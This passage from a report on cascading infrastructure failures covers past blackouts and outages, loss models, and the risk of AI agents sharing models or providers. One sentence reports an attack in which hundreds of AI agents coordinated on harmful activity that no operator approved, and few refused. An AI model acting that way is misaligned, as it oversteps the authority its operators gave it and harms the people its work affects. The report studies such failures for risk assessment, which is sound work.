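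Italy also escaped the trap in the model, because repair never depended completely on the failed networks. The rest of the European grid was still live and could supply the north. Local crews had written instructions for the first stages of a restart and could follow them without contact with Rome. When remote control failed, people could drive to a substation and operate it. These methods were slower than normal operation, but they kept *α* below 1.

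*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) models a different case, in which repair begins while the cascade is still spreading. After each round of failures, failed pairs of nodes next to the working part of both networks have a given probability of being repaired. If the initial damage is not too great, the two networks recover fully when this probability is above a critical value and collapse when it is below. The Italian collapse was too fast for any repair crew to stop, but the restoration resembled the model in that engineers mostly worked outwards from the parts of the grid that already had power.

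The equations of Danziger and Barabási fit the Italian case only roughly. They describe many separate repairs that can happen at the same time, whereas engineers restart a national grid in sequence, and each section needs either a neighbouring section that already has power or a power station that can start without outside power. Nobody has estimated *α* for Italy, and there is little to calculate it from without an estimate of the hours lost to communications failures.

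After the blackout, Rome's control centre and its Swiss counterpart acted on the weakness by installing direct phone lines that did not rely on any other carrier. Rome then extended the arrangement to the grid operators in France, Austria, Slovenia and Greece.

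## How often past failures crossed sectors, and what joint failure costs

A 1998 US presidential directive described many of the country's infrastructures as historically separate systems that "had little interdependence" until automation linked them. Setola, Luiijf and Theocharidou (2016) quote the passage in *Critical Infrastructures, Protection and Resilience* to explain why governments began to study cascades. People who fear that AI agents would link sectors that used to fail separately assume much the same history, but outage records support only part of it. Failures were already crossing sectors fairly often in the 2000s. Most spread in one direction, from energy and telecommunications to other sectors, and they seldom spread far.

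### Counting cascades from news reports

The main evidence comes from a database of serious infrastructure failures reported by news media around the world. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) analyzed the European incidents in the database, which then held just over 2,375 incidents in total. They found that fewer sectors started cascades than many dependency models suggest, and that the reports hardly ever described a cascade between sectors that depended on each other. The database had grown to more than 4,500 events by June 2009, and Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) reached the same conclusions in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*.

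Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) also used news reports in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*. They found that cascades are not rare, but that they follow a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, and most stop quickly. In their view, this weakens the case for more intrusive government oversight. The same five researchers wrote all three papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

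By 2016, according to Setola and colleagues, the Dutch research organisation TNO had recorded more than 9,550 disruptions since 2005, which had caused 12,400 infrastructure services to fail through cascading. That is an average of 1.3 services per disruption. This average does not show what share of disruptions crossed sectors, because a few very large cascades could produce the same average as many small ones.

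*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) summarises statistics showing that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps from the start. They do reach many sectors, because so many rely directly on electricity and communications. The typical cascade is therefore wide and shallow, as when a power cut directly stops trains, tills and phone masts.

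### What the counts miss

News reports distort these counts in both directions. A fault that stays inside one company seldom makes the news, so the share of failures that cross sectors probably looks larger than it is. But reporters can't easily see when a failure spreads back to the network where it started. If a blackout disables a control link and the lost link then makes the blackout worse, the newspaper reports only the blackout. The small number of reported mutual failures is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

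Near misses also go unrecorded, since operators rarely report them outside the company. A telecommunications failure in Rome in 2004 shows how much such a record would leave out. A burst pipe in the cooling plant flooded a major exchange, which cut the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. The operator did not know which services relied on the exchange and warned nobody while it tried to fix the problem. Telephones in a large part of Rome were dead for about six hours, some 5,000 bank branches and 3,000 post offices across Italy lost their communications, and 70% of check-in desks at Rome airport stopped working.

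The electricity distributor also lost the ability to monitor and control half of the city's grid. The power stayed on, although Setola and colleagues say the city came close to a blackout. A second fault on the grid during those six hours could have made the cascade two-way.

Slow chains are also easy to miss. *Common cascade risk models and how to use them* describes one that began in 2010, when a heatwave, drought and wildfires in western Russia destroyed 17% of the wheat harvest. Russia banned wheat exports, and international prices rose sharply. More people in the UK turned to food banks, and political unrest grew in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. The unrest had many other causes, so nobody can say how much of it the drought caused. A database of infrastructure outages would probably not record any of these later steps.

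*Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) points out that researchers use different databases and have no standard method of collecting data on failures. In the incident statistics of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, one incident can count in several sectors, so the sector percentages can add up to more than 100% and their sum overstates the number of incidents.

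Studies that start from disasters find much longer cascades than the news databases do. Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, reviewed 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025 and found an average of about seven steps. The review deliberately left out small cascades, and its steps include landslides, displaced people and other effects outside infrastructure. It therefore describes severe cascades, and the news databases are a better guide to ordinary ones. Even among the severe cases, the more complex group averaged 7.6 steps and the moderate group 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Bahmani concludes that which functions fail matters more than the number of steps.

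The counts begin too late to show whether sectors failed separately before the 1990s, but they do show that joint failures predate AI agents. Agents could still change the pattern, for example by giving cascades more places to start or by letting failures spread back along links that now run one way.

### Texas, February 2021

Gas and electricity in Texas had such a return path. Many power stations burn gas as it arrives by pipeline, and many gas wells, processing plants and compressors need electricity. During a severe cold spell in February 2021, both supplies failed, and each failure made the other worse.

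At 01:20 on 15 February 2021, the Texas grid operator ERCOT began to cut off customers because power stations were failing faster than it could replace their output, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability organisation NERC. Half an hour later the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, had fallen below 59.4 Hz, where it stayed for a little over four minutes. Power stations were set to disconnect after nine minutes below that level, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The cuts lasted almost three days and at their peak disconnected 20,000 MW of demand.

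Some of those power cuts hit the gas industry. Most gas facilities had not registered as critical customers, so the electricity companies did not know to spare them. Gas production in Texas had already begun to fall before the cuts because wells and equipment were freezing, and it eventually dropped by almost half. Power stations then lacked fuel, in addition to the problems the cold caused them directly.

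According to the inquiry's figures, problems with gas supply caused just over a quarter of the power station failures in the region, while freezing equipment at the stations caused 44%. Loss of electricity accounted for about a fifth of the fall in gas production, and some of that electricity was lost because the storm had brought down power lines. If the gas shortage at power stations had the same causes as the overall fall in production, only about one station failure in twenty happened because an earlier loss of power had reduced the gas supply.

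Texas is therefore evidence of two-way failure, which the news databases hardly contain. But the cold was a common cause that hit both systems directly, and most of the damage would have happened without any feedback between them. Operators also shed demand in time to prevent total collapse. Texas had few power lines to neighbouring grids, so it could import little of the power it lacked.

Outside the energy sector, water plants lost power, pipes froze, and well over ten million people had to boil their tap water. The state's health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Some people died of cold in their own homes, and others of carbon monoxide from improvised heating. Losing power in the cold was so dangerous because electric heaters stop working and gas furnaces usually need electricity for their fans.

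### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout began entirely within the electricity system, and no failure in telephones, payments or transport contributed to it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, found that voltages rose too high and power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, and both countries' grids collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

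The effects spread at different speeds. Trains stopped almost at once, and Spanish emergency services had to evacuate about 35,000 passengers. Metro systems closed and traffic lights went out, while the main airports kept operating on generators with fewer flights.

Communications failed in two stages. Data from the internet company Cloudflare show that Portugal's traffic immediately fell by about half compared with the previous week, and was down by about 90% five hours later. In Spain, the drop grew from about 60% to 80% over the same period. The first drop came mostly from home routers and other equipment with no battery. The later one probably came from batteries running down in masts, exchanges and people's phones, since it happened long after the grid had collapsed. A study that measured only the first minutes would have badly underestimated how much telecommunications depended on the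 grid.

The disruption to card payments was severe but short. Spain's main employers' federation, CEOE, estimated soon afterwards that the blackout had cost the economy about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. That is a little over a third of an average day's output, although the blackout stopped much of the country for most of a day. Early estimates are rough, but the figure is plausible because many people bought the next day what they could not buy on Monday.

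### A model in which losses simply add up

An economist who wants to estimate what a joint failure costs often starts with the inoperability input-output model. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced it in 2001, building on Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. It gives each sector a number *x* between 0, when it works normally, and 1, when it has stopped completely. In matrix form,

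*x* = *Ax* + *c*.

Here *c* is the direct damage a shock does to each sector, and each entry in *A* is the share of one sector's work that stops if another sector stops completely.

Take electricity and telephones. Suppose that losing all telephones would stop 10% of the electricity sector, and that losing all electricity would stop 60% of the telephone sector. Then

*x*₁ = 0.1*x*₂ + *c*₁

*x*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + *c*₂,

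where *x*₁ is the loss in electricity and *x*₂ the loss in telephones. Solving the two equations gives

*x*₁ = (*c*₁ + 0.1*c*₂) / 0.94

*x*₂ = (*c*₂ + 0.6*c*₁) / 0.94.

Dividing by 0.94 accounts for damage that goes round the loop, which adds about 6% in this example. If electricity normally produces €100 million of value a day and telephones €50 million, the model gives these costs.

| Direct damage | Electricity lost | Telephones lost | Cost per day |
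|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of electricity | 21.3% | 12.8% | €27.7 million |
| 30% of telephones | 3.2% | 31.9% | €19.1 million |
| Both at once | 24.5% | 44.7% | €46.8 million |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. This holds for any number of sectors and any dependencies, because the solution is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The same fixed matrix multiplies every shock, so the effect of two shocks together is the sum of their separate effects. Doubling the damage doubles the cost, and there is no threshold at which the system collapses. A study that uses this model therefore cannot show that joint failure is worse than the separate failures added together.

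Researchers have made the model more realistic. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) adds time and lets infrastructures move between several states of partial failure. It uses linked power and water networks as its example. *Critical Infrastructure failure escalates the macroeconomic impacts of disasters* tracks losses through supply chains into other regions, because conventional assessments tend to overlook the production that firms lose when infrastructure fails.

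Such chains can make a shock much more damaging without making joint shocks worse than separate ones. Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, find that cascades raise the risk of losing services about fivefold compared with direct damage alone. Bahmani cites their range, in which cascades account for 64% to 89% of service disruptions, making the total roughly three to nine times the direct disruption. But if cascades multiply every shock by five, two shocks at once still cause the same total disruption as they would a month apart.

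### When joint failure costs more than the sum, and when it costs less

Joint failure can also cost less than the linear model suggests. A shop that needs both electricity and a phone connection to sell anything loses two days of sales if the power fails one Monday and the phones fail the next, but only one day if both fail on the same Monday. Losses overlap in this way to some extent when sectors share customers, which partly explains why a national blackout can cost less than a list of everything it stopped would suggest.

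Two failures do more harm together than separately when one service can stand in for the other. A customer who can pay by card or in cash loses little if only one method fails, but cannot buy food if both do.

A backup generator can replace the grid only until its fuel runs out. Suppose a telephone exchange has fuel for 24 hours and normally gets a delivery every day. If the grid fails for three days, deliveries keep the generator running. If the roads close for three days, the exchange runs on grid power and needs no fuel. If both happen together, the exchange has no power for 48 hours, although adding the losses from the two separate failures would predict no loss.

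Something close to this happened in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Falling debris damaged a Verizon building that served 34,000 customers in Lower Manhattan, and flooding disabled its batteries. Two other switching centres were still running on generators, but according to Setola and colleagues, the police would not let Verizon into the closed area to refuel them, and the emergency services lost the remaining communications that depended on those centres. The police later let in only Verizon repair crews, so workers from AT&T and other companies got in by wearing Verizon T-shirts.

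Cost limits most fallbacks. Stefanini notes that backup power is expensive, so users generally install only enough to run essential functions for a limited time. A fallback that is adequate for a sector's usual outages can therefore fail when a failure in another sector prolongs the outage.

Organisations may also cut services before anything has broken. When freezing rain covered the northern Netherlands in black ice in January 2016, ice on high-voltage lines made them swing and caused dips in the power supply. Hospitals still had electricity, but they judged the risk of losing it too high and cancelled all surgery that was not needed to save lives. A database that records only failed services would leave out those cancellations.

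The extra cost of a joint failure is hard to measure because it means comparing that failure with similar separate ones. The closest thing to such a comparison is the Houston study by Danziger and Barabási, in which power cuts near flooded roads lasted much longer than those further away. The study measures time without power, not money, and the flooded roads may not explain the whole difference.

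Bahmani's review gives weaker support. It linked each failure in its 43 disasters to an underlying weakness, and 38% of the links were to a lack of spare capacity or backups and 35% to dependence between systems. But Bahmani screened the studies alone. The review also included only severe cascades, so it cannot show how often connected systems with poor backups get through a disaster without one. It excluded deliberate harm, so its 45 years of cases contain no wars or terrorist attacks.

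The threshold is clearer in simulations. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms* modelled power and water systems that depend on each other. In 89% of runs, the initial line failures caused no outage at substations or in the water system, and in 96% the power failures did not reach the water system. Large cascades across both systems occurred in about 3.7% of runs, so most of the failures that reached the water system became large. A planner who looked at the average run would see almost no joint risk, although a rare run could be very bad.

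There is good reason to expect joint failures to cause extra losses in particular places, mainly where fallbacks share a weakness or depend on another sector for supplies. No one has measured a general multiplier for these losses, so any such figure, for AI agents or anything else, is an estimate from a model.

### Do past crises limit how bad a joint failure could be?

Modern economies have survived bank crises, national blackouts, telephone failures and fuel shortages, but in each case the other sectors kept working and helped with the repair. In a banking crisis, central banks can still send payments over working networks. During Italy's 2003 blackout, neighbouring grids were live and drivers could reach substations. Past recoveries therefore don't show that a failure of all four sectors at once would be only somewhat worse.

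A power grid can meet the usual safety rule for the loss of any single component and still collapse after losing two. Similarly, a society that can withstand the loss of any one sector may not withstand the loss of several together. Organisations often plan for the loss of just one. Setola and colleagues report that before September 2001, New York's infrastructure operators and financial institutions each had emergency plans that assumed only their own infrastructure had failed.

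This argument is sound, but it shows only that crises in a single sector cannot set a limit, and history contains many crises in several sectors at once. In the Second World War, bombing destroyed power stations, railways, ports and housing in the same cities, and both West Germany and Japan had rebuilt their economies within about two decades. The 2011 earthquake in Japan caused a tsunami and a nuclear accident, and according to Bahmani, these events disrupted supply chains, other infrastructure and long-term recovery, among other things. The COVID-19 pandemic closed workplaces, schools and borders in most of the world within a few weeks.

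Those cases make it much harder to argue that joint failure would automatically be catastrophic. People repaired what they could, shared what was left and found substitutes that planners had not listed. A model with fixed dependencies leaves this out, so it tends to overestimate how long a failure would last.

None of these events disabled finance, energy, logistics and communications across many countries at once. War and earthquakes destroyed a great deal in some places, but other regions or countries could still send food, fuel and equipment. The pandemic reached almost everywhere, but power grids and communication networks kept working, and millions of people used them to work from home. A simultaneous failure of all four sectors across many countries would remove much of the help that other places could send. But if the cause were software, the physical equipment might remain intact,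 which would make recovery far easier than after a bombing.

Future losses could exceed the largest on record. Setola and colleagues warn that severe events may be so rare that recent history contains no example of the dependency that matters. They add that older events are a less reliable guide to the present because digital technology keeps changing how infrastructures operate. Past crises can show which fallbacks helped and that societies often recover from failures in many sectors. They cannot establish an upper limit on the harm, nor are they evidence that it would be unlimited.

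### Long disruption and permanent loss

A cascade can last for months or kill many people without ending a society's ability to recover. In *Network Resilience*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) distinguish two meanings of resilience. Engineers usually mean how quickly a system returns to normal, while ecologists mean how large a shock it can absorb before it settles into a different stable state, as when a forest turns into savanna and does not grow back. The paper uses the Italian blackout as an example of resilience in the engineering sense.

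Most of the damage from infrastructure failures fits the engineering meaning, even when recovery is slow. In Bahmani's review, 30 of the 43 disasters left a hazard that authorities had to keep managing, such as unstable slopes or contamination. Infrastructure recovered slowly in 46% of the more complex cases and 37% of the moderate ones. The damage was heavy, but nearly all of those societies kept repairing and rebuilding.

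The second meaning would require something that prevents recovery. In a model, recovery coupling can do this when two damaged networks each need the other for repair and no slower method exists. In practice, the deadlock would have to occur everywhere at once and persist despite every attempt to improvise, which is a much stronger condition than a bad winter without power. Losing the people who know how to run equipment by hand, or the factories that make spare parts, would make it more likely.

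Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar test to catastrophes involving AI. They do not count a disaster as existential if people survive, can restore enough of civilisation's capacity and still have meaningful control over their future. They also point out that financial collapse or the loss of communications does not by itself imply extinction, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who claims that a joint failure would cause permanent loss therefore has to explain why intervention, adaptation and repair would all fail, which evidence of spread across sectors does not do.

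## Shared models and providers as a single cause of failure

If AI agents in finance, energy, logistics and communications all run on one model, a fault in that model can cause them all to stop or make errors at once. The four sectors could then fail on the same day without any failure spreading from one to another. The damage would depend on how much essential work the agents do and how many of them share a provider.

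### How far agents already act

The best figures come from finance. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. *AI Agents for Financial Services* (Clawson), a blog post from the software company Workmate, puts the share of firms with active agents at 52%, citing the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to the post, four of the five most common uses are back-office work.

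These percentages count firms, so a bank with one minor agent counts as much as a bank that relies on hundreds. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey done with the Financial Conduct Authority, also counted individual uses of AI. According to The Stack, only 2% of uses involved fully automated decisions. A further 55% automated some decisions, and most uses were of low importance to the firm. Those figures are two years old, but the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on the survey in 2026 while the regulators prepared an update. Most financial firms may now have agents that act, but none of these figures measures how much essential work would stop without them.

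For the other three sectors, company announcements give examples but no sector-wide totals. In 2025 California's grid operator said it would test software that advises its engineers by reading reports of planned outages. The freight broker C.H. Robinson said its agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including price quotes and orders. Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that looks for faults in a mobile network and can correct some of them. Use has probably grown since, but three announcements are too few to show what is typical.

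### A few suppliers behind many firms

Most financial firms build on models they buy from outside suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* summarises the 2026 Cambridge survey of 628 organisations. OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the industry respondents, ahead of Google and Anthropic. It also supplied 48% of the regulators surveyed, so an OpenAI outage could hamper some of the authorities who would have to deal with its effects. But firms can use several suppliers, so an outage would not necessarily stop all of the 76%.

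The Bank of England's survey measured concentration differently, using the share held by the three largest outside suppliers. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives that share as 73% for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data, so cloud computing was more concentrated than models in that survey.

Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) puts Amazon, the largest cloud company, at about 30% of the world market, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 13%. If each sector used the three in those proportions, a complete failure at Amazon would hit every sector at once, but only about 30% of each sector's cloud computing. Funcas also gives Nvidia 92% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. This dependence is different because chips already in use keep running when Nvidia's own operations fail, although a design flaw could still affect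 all of them.

Some shared suppliers are hard to see. Two banks may buy agents from different software companies that both rent the same model, or their agents may use different models that run in the same data centre. The Dubai Financial Services Authority warns in *Frontier and agentic AI* that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. A single firm cannot fully check for this, because it rarely knows who its suppliers' suppliers are.

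*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, lists shared models as one way failures spread between systems, though a fault in a shared model is, strictly speaking, a common cause of failures rather than a way they spread.

### One cause in four sectors

Suppose finance, energy, logistics and communications each have a 1% chance of a major failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four sectors fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose a tenth of each sector's failures come from one cause that hits all four. That cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, so the chance that all four fail in the same year is about 1 in 1,000.

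Joint failure has become 100,000 times more likely, but each sector still fails 1% of the time, so a regulator who watched only one sector would see no change in its failure rate.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *p* is the chance that a sector fails and *β* is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, the chance that all four fail is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)⁴.

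Even a very small *β* outweighs the second term.

| Share of failures from the common cause | Chance that all four sectors fail in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Better engineering inside each sector hardly changes the last row. If every sector halved the failures that are purely its own, each sector's yearly risk of failure would fall from 1% to 0.55%, but the chance of joint failure would still be about 1 in 1,000.

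Fallbacks make a much larger difference. If each sector has an even chance of carrying on without its agents, and the four fallbacks are independent, the risk falls to about 1 in 16,000. If each fallback works nine times in ten, it falls to roughly 1 in 10 million. But if the fallback in every sector is a second agent on the same model, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

The example exaggerates the change in one respect, because the four sectors are not independent today. They all need electricity, and storms and blackouts already disrupt them together. If such events already have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a joint failure, a shared model with the same chance would double the risk instead of multiplying it by 100,000. The figure of one tenth is also an assumption. Nobody can estimate it for AI agents from outage records until agents have done essential work for some years.

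### A floor that more agents do not lower

Companies often reduce risk by spreading it. For example, an insurer with 10,000 unrelated customers has steadier losses than one with ten. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that spreading risk stops working when AI agents share a model. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

They write the harm done by agent *k* as

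*L_k* = *a_k J* + *ξ_k*.

Here *J* is the shared shock, which has size *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. The factor *a_k* measures how strongly the shock affects that agent and averages 1 across all agents. The last term, *ξ_k*, is the harm from the agent's own mistakes. It averages *μ* and is independent of the shock and of other agents' mistakes.

Risk is measured by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. If *t* is the share of cases that count as the worst, and *p* is no larger than *t*, then as the number of agents grows the expected shortfall per agent approaches

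*Mp*/*t* + *μ*.

The number of agents does not appear in this expression. Suppose the shock has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in a year and costs 100 per agent, and an agent's own mistakes cost 1 on average. The shock then occurs in half of the worst 1% of years. Those years cost 101 per agent and the other half cost about 1, so the average across the worst 1% is about 51. The table assumes that the cost of each agent's own mistakes follows an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones are rare.

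| Number of agents | Worst 1% of years, own mistakes only | Worst 1% of years, with the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 53.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 51.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 51.0 |

A large group of agents has almost the same loss every year if losses come only from each agent's own mistakes. When the shared shock is added, going from one agent to 10,000 reduces the loss in the worst years by only about 5%.

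The proof is sound, but much of the result comes from assuming that a shared shock exists, so it cannot show how likely such a shock is for real agents or how much harm it would do. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as the main open problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives some support from simulated financial markets, where language models behaved similarly, so part of their combined action did not average out.

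In this example, splitting the agents evenly among five models lowers the average loss in the worst 1% of years from 51 to about 21.5, if the models fail independently and each has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in a given year. Some model then fails in about one year in 40 instead of one in 200, but each failure affects only a fifth of the agents.

For actions that nobody can undo, Nagaraj and Lee find that only removing the agents' ability to perform the action or exposing fewer agents to the common fault lowers the floor. Monitoring does not help, because their model assumes that it detects the action only after it has happened. They acknowledge, for a single agent, that a review that blocks some actions in time would weaken the result. A bank that holds large payments for an hour before sending them would have such a review.

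A deliberate attack can be worse than an accident. When more agents share a model, an attacker gains more from breaking into it, while finding a way in may be no harder. In that case, according to Nagaraj and Lee, adding agents raises the minimum risk of failure.

### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulated what might follow if an attacker compromised a company that supplies AI to banks. The simulated system had 60 vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 service links between vendors and banks and 1,400 loans or other exposures among the banks. The largest vendor served 194 of the banks, and the median vendor served 32.

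Until it installs a fix, an infected vendor can infect any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and it damages its customers' operations. Badly damaged banks then pass losses to the banks they deal with. The first step is a common cause of failure, and the later steps are propagation.

In 150 runs, attacks on the most critical vendors caused about 8.3 times the average loss of attacks on the middle group, although those vendors' criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high. Leytes attributes the difference to the two kinds of spread reinforcing each other.

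This is weak evidence about real banks. The data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against treating any of the numbers as a forecast. The simulation also makes it very easy for an attack to spread between vendors, because the infection can pass directly between any two that share a customer. The largest vendor serves 88% of the banks, so nearly every other vendor can catch the infection from it. In reality, two suppliers to one bank may have no connection through which an attack could travel. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime and so has a commercial interest in how banks see such risks. The simulation covers only one sector, so it cannot show whether the same attack would stop ports or power grids.

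Data from real banks have not settled whether sharing AI models or providers would make banks fail together. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 809 US financial institutions and concluded that generative AI is making the banking system "algorithmically coupled". It counted a bank as an adopter if its official filings mentioned generative AI, and found that adoption by one bank was associated with higher profits at banks of similar size. Higher profits are not evidence of shared failure, and the study measured connections between banks by their size, not by whether they used the same AI supplier.

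### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Ordinary software has already caused this kind of failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations used many of them for important work.

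Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks' customers could not reach their accounts. In Britain, Sky News went off the air for part of the morning, and emergency call centres in several US states had trouble. These organisations failed because they had all installed the same update in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, not because the failure spread from one to another.

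Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file. Most organisations were working again within a day or two, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Electricity grids, telephone networks and the main stock exchanges kept running. The update did not crash Apple or Linux computers, or Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software.

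The update therefore disrupted logistics severely, finance and communications partly, and energy very little. This is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can reach several sectors within an hour or two, and that it may not stop each one completely.

### Amazon's cloud, October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. According to Amazon, two automated programs that update internet addresses got out of sync, and one deleted the address of a widely used database. The database was intact, but other programs could not find it. Amazon restored the address in under three hours but took much longer to clear the failures that had built up in services that rely on the database.

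The outage affected the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Lloyds Bank, Britain's tax authority and the messaging service Signal. Most of Amazon's other regions kept working, although some services elsewhere relied on Virginia for particular functions. Shops could still take cash and many kinds of card, and power grids and phone networks did not depend on the missing database.

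A failure of a shared AI model would probably resemble this outage more than CrowdStrike's. Most agents reach their model over the internet, so the provider can restore an earlier version for everyone without sending technicians to each customer. But if the model had been giving wrong answers instead of none, restoring the earlier version would not reverse the trades, deliveries or network changes that agents had already made.

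Payment systems have had similar trouble without any outside supplier. TARGET, the euro area's system for large payments, had an outage in February 2025, and the Bank of England's equivalent had a fault in 2023. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) mention both in an IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They argue that AI makes simultaneous incidents more likely, mainly because attackers can find flaws in widely shared software faster and use them against many targets at once.

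### How often different models make the same mistake

People notice an outage quickly, but an error shared by several agents is harder to spot because the agents keep running and agree with one another. In tests, language models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would predict.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models shared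 more errors, even when different companies had built them.

The same researchers also simulated employers who use AI to choose applicants for interview, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on another model to accept them.

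*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on about a third of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same item, but this happened 51 times.

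Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. People's judgements overlap too, but less. The same measure for human annotators was 5.8 on this test, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two others.

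These tests measure reading and general knowledge, so their percentages cannot be used as the *β* of a power grid or a port. They do show that calculations which treat different models as independent underestimate how often those models fail together.

Agents can also share a willingness to do something harmful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Because the agents worked together, it is unclear from the attack how much of their behaviour came from similar models and how much from influencing one another.

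### Would a variety of models solve the problem?

A natural remedy is to use models from different developers, so that one can catch another's errors or replace it if it fails. The evidence suggests that this helps somewhat with wrong answers.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then let groups of programs vote on each answer. Groups of five raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement, so using different models helped, but their errors were still far from independent. The problem is not limited to AI. In a well-known experiment of the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson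 found that programs written by human teams did not fail independently either.

Choosing the models carefully can help further. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' responses to everyday prompts and measured how differently the models construct their text. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Once the researchers controlled for this measure, differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors, so two models that seem to disagree a lot in conversation may still fail together.

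Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety often achieves so little. They studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If each model wrongly accepts a share *e* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*e*² + *r e*(1 − *e*).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, 9.8% will. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, their average for different families, reduces this only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%. In this example, a user gains more from two accurate models of the same family than from two less accurate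 models of different families.

Their measurements showed an even smaller benefit from using models from different families. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims. For two models from the same family, the figure was 9.8% under one method of reading the models' judgements and 8.4% under another. All 15 models had openly available weights, so the results may be different for the best commercial models.

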